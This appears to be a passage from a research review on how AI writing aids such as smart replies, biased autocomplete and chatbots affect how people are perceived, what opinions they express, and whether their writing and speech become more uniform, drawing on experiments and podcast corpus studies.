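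Vannoy and colleagues attribute the conflicting results partly to method, since the penalties come mainly from imagined scenarios and the benefits from live chats. But the studies also differ in what people knew. In Study 1, recipients could not know which messages were smart replies, so they could credit a friendly remark to their partner. The labeling experiments kept the wording the same and changed only what people were told about its origin. Friendly wording can therefore improve someone's image while knowledge of AI help damages it. Because people are bad at guessing who uses smart replies, users can get most of the benefit while much of the suspicion falls on people who typed their own messages.

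Khadpe and colleagues' explanation would also account for how Allo users treated an uncooperative partner. These users knew that the app suggested replies, so they may have wondered whether it had suggested some of the partner's refusals. But by the same reasoning they should have trusted a friendly partner less, and in the successful conversations trust was higher with Allo. Either the explanation is incomplete or the difference between the apps distorted that result.

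The penalty may also be smaller for smart replies than for the messages in the labeling experiments. People expect effort from an apology or a love letter, but "Sounds good" takes almost none even when someone types it. To test this, researchers would need to label smart replies in a live chat and ask people to rate each other. Study 2 came close by telling participants that AI would suggest replies, but Hohenstein and colleagues report no partner ratings from it.

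## Wider evidence that AI writing help changes what people express

A smart reply changes one message slightly, but a few companies offer similar suggestions to very many people. Hohenstein and colleagues ask whether people could gradually lose their personal styles and start to sound alike. Malte Jung, a member of the team, also warned in Neuroscience News that whoever controls the algorithm may influence how people talk and what they think of each other. The experiments on tone don't settle either concern. For example, everyone's messages could become a little more cheerful and still differ from one another as much as before.

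A 2018 Daily Beast article, *Are Silicon Valley’s Autoreplies Taking Over Our Minds?*, gives a small example of such control. Instagram had begun suggesting emojis for comments, supposedly based on the ones each person used most. The reporter's fourth suggestion was a big red heart, which the reporter seldom used, whereas on other apps the fourth was a knife.

Jeff Hancock of Stanford raised the possibility of language change "at Google scale" in an interview with Stanford HAI, but added that people might have said the same things anyway. The linguist Gretchen McCulloch told The Daily Beast that people have long borrowed phrases from greeting cards, song lyrics and proverbs and made them their own. Smart replies differ from greeting cards, which come from many publishers and contain verses the recipient can see someone else wrote. One company supplies the replies just as a person is deciding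 what to say, and the recipient usually takes them for the sender's own words.

McCulloch had also heard from people who avoid the suggested wording because they don't want to sound like a machine. Suggestions could therefore lead some people to use the common phrases less.

### Experiments with predictive text and co-writing

Experiments can test Hancock's doubt by comparing people who get suggestions with people who don't. In *Predictive text encourages predictable writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), people who wrote image captions with predictive text produced shorter captions, with fewer words the system had not predicted, so they would not have written quite the same thing anyway. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier experiments in which positively slanted suggestions led to more positive writing.

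*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a later experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI assistant that was biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias, and significantly more likely to say afterward that they held that opinion.

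Bhat and colleagues examined how this happens, using logs from 1,291 writing sessions and interviews with 19 other people who watched replays of their own sessions. The question and approximate sample size match those of Jakesch's experiment, so the logs probably come from it and are not an independent replication. On average, people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner. They spent at least 37 seconds of a roughly four-minute task evaluating suggestions.

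People wrote more about the topics their assistant suggested. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the positive one wrote more about global connections. Because Bhat and colleagues compared groups with different assistants, this is good evidence that suggestions steer what people discuss. Essays written with AI also covered a narrower range of topics, but this is weaker evidence that AI reduces variety in general, because each assistant argued only one side and some narrowing was therefore built into the experiment.

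Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. One interviewee disliked how positive the assistant's suggestions about social media were and began arguing against them, which meant writing about the topics they raised. Another denied having been influenced "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions", although users did not choose which ideas appeared on the screen.

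Two larger experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in March 2026, used newer models and measured attitudes more carefully. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor testing. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

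The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. This group was self-selected, but people who refuse every suggestion probably disagree with the AI more than most, which would make a shift toward its position harder to detect. Self-selection is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, felon voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 supplied the biased suggestions. Those given the suggestions again moved toward the AI's position, while the control group didn't. Warning people about the bias, before or just after they wrote, made no difference. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so the new opinions may have faded within days.

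The National Science Foundation's page for the preprint *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* also summarizes an experiment in which 200 people introduced themselves to others with help from a model that favored one of three subjects: interests, work or hospitality. The results suggest that the model's bias affected what people said about themselves.

For evidence on uniformity, the most relevant experiment is Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. The researchers had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favorite food, a favorite celebrity and a favorite holiday, and then write an email asking their boss for two weeks off. About half of them received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The researchers turned each essay into a vector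 and compared pairs of essays on the same topic:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it (d = 0.44). Essays also became more alike within each country, by smaller amounts. The reported P values overstate the certainty of these results because the main test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent when they come from only 118 people.

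A second test supports the finding. Agarwal and colleagues trained a program to guess each writer's country. For the emails, which contained no festivals or local dishes that would reveal the country, it was right 82.9% of the time when people wrote without AI and 60% when they wrote with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the people who wrote with AI, so the suggestions had removed most of the difference the program relied on.

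The evidence that this was a move toward American writing is weaker. AI brought Indians' essays closer to those Americans wrote unaided (d = 0.22), but it also brought Americans' essays closer to unaided Indian ones (d = 0.12). The suggestions were plainly Western. For Indian participants, the first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. But people mostly kept to their own choices. Indians wrote about Christmas in 3 of 24 essays without AI and 5 of 36 with it.

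The changes were clearer in how people described those choices. An Indian participant without AI wrote about making biryani in the Malabar style and serving it with lemon pickle and date chutney, while another with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". AI also raised the variety of words within Indian essays to about the American level. Individual essays can therefore use more varied words even as essays by different people become more alike.

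None of this shows a lasting change in anyone's own language. On average, 53% of the text in Indians' essays and 42% in Americans' came from GPT-4o, so the essays were bound to share some of its style. To find out whether people keep writing that way, researchers would have to have the same people write again without the suggestions.

These experiments retest some of the smart-reply findings with newer models, though not the latest ones. GPT-4o's suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, which fits the faster messaging in Hohenstein and colleagues' first study. The experiments also confirm that the content of suggestions shapes the finished text. But participants wrote alone, so the experiments don't retest whether suggestions make live conversations more positive or improve how partners see each other.

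The results on opinions may not apply to smart replies, because a 24-word suggestion can contain an argument and "Sounds good" barely can. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* notes that the influence may matter little when AI completes simple emails. Someone who taps "Sounds good" has usually already decided to agree, but someone who asks a language model for a full draft may leave the reasons, order and tone to the model. A full draft presumably has a larger effect on the text, but these experiments didn't measure that effect because people accepted suggestions a phrase or sentence at a time.

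### Writing and speech since ChatGPT

Researchers can use large collections of text to check whether the effects extend beyond experiments. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that almost no webpages had AI-written text before 2022, but nearly a quarter did by August 2026. The estimate is based on more than 5 million pages and corrects for AI detectors' errors. AI text was most common on pages that few others link to, and less common on government and university sites than on commercial ones. The study measures how much text AI now supplies, but not whether people write differently when they work alone or whether the web has become more uniform.

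It is also unclear whether text from language models is more cheerful than human text. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of research, reports that AI text is consistently more neutral, but that studies disagree about which has more positive or negative sentiment. In one study it covers, AI-written news contained less fear and anger than human news. In another, AI-written hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones. The older smart replies tended to be positive, but that may not be true of everything a language model writes.

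A word like "delve" in written text may have come straight from a chatbot, so researchers have turned to unscripted speech. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts and compared episodes from before and after 2022. On a weighted average, 20 words that chatbots overuse became about 23% more common, while their synonyms rose by an insignificant 3%.

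The results for individual words were more mixed. Fourteen rose and six fell, but only seven of the changes were significant, including declines for "crucial" and "realm". "Align" rose from 19 to 26 uses per million words, but this may be because technology podcasts now talk more about aligning AI with human goals. Anderson and colleagues balanced the number of episodes from each show but not the number of words. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so part of the rise could reflect that show's vocabulary. The researchers leave open whether AI caused the change.

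Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, which they have since revised and extended. They analyzed 824,634 podcast episodes that software had screened for unscripted speech. For each word that ChatGPT favors, they found a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used this mix to estimate how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT.

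In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It barely rose in a general sample of podcasts and fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates from before ChatGPT, they found no comparable rise.

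Use of "delve" then declined, falling to 35% below the estimate in the general sample. By then, newer models were using the word less, and the public had learned to recognize it as a sign of AI. Less exposure alone should have returned its use to the old level, so the further drop suggests people were avoiding the word, as McCulloch's acquaintances avoided smart replies. Use of other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed elevated.

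Podcast data can't show who had used ChatGPT, so Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The researchers assigned the synonyms at random, so the chatbot's word choice caused the difference.

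This is direct evidence that AI can change the words people choose on their own, at least for a few minutes. People also pick up words from human partners, but a single chatbot can influence millions of people at once, which is unusual. Both podcast studies follow selected words, and neither measures whether speakers have come to sound more alike overall or more positive.

### Advice and help with difficult conversations

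Some people ask AI what to say and then write the message themselves. They might ask whether to apologize after an argument or stand by their opinion. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, call this AI-guided communication. It falls outside the usual definition of AI-mediated communication because the software does not write or change the message. It could still influence what people express, and the message would contain no AI wording for the recipient to notice.

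Wan and Hwang interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, between June and August 2025. Participants mainly used AI for difficult situations in close relationships. Some said friends always took their side, while AI seemed neutral. They felt its advice calmed them and made them more empathetic and better at communicating, but some doubted themselves or worried about losing what made them unique. Wan and Hwang suggest that people may rely on AI less as they learn from its advice.

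These interviews show why people value the advice, but they can't establish that anyone's language changed, because the researchers relied on self-reports from people who already used AI this way. The impression of neutrality may also be mistaken, since most people in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments found the deliberately biased suggestions reasonable and balanced.

AI could help in a difficult conversation by suggesting more considerate wording. Suggestions that only reword a point someone has already decided to make are probably less likely to change their opinions than the biased suggestions in those experiments, which could supply new arguments.

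AI can also help people who are offering support. Vannoy and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which people who received AI suggestions while replying to someone seeking emotional support wrote more empathetic replies than a control group. People who struggled to express empathy gained the most. This benefits the recipient, but the finding covers only messages that people wrote while they could see the suggestions.

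In another experiment that Vannoy and colleagues review, people talked to a chatbot or wrote in a journal. The chatbot answered negative remarks in slightly more positive language, and people's messages gradually became more positive. This resembles the contagion that Hohenstein and colleagues reported in one of their two smart-reply studies. But people may also cheer up as they talk a problem through, whatever the chatbot's tone.

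The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from three large experiments on professional writing, also in the review. People who had practiced with AI did better on a later test without it than people who had practiced alone, even though they reported putting in less effort. People who only looked at AI-written examples improved just as much, so they seem to have learned by imitation. Learning from the same examples could also make people's unaided writing more alike, but the reported results cover only its quality.
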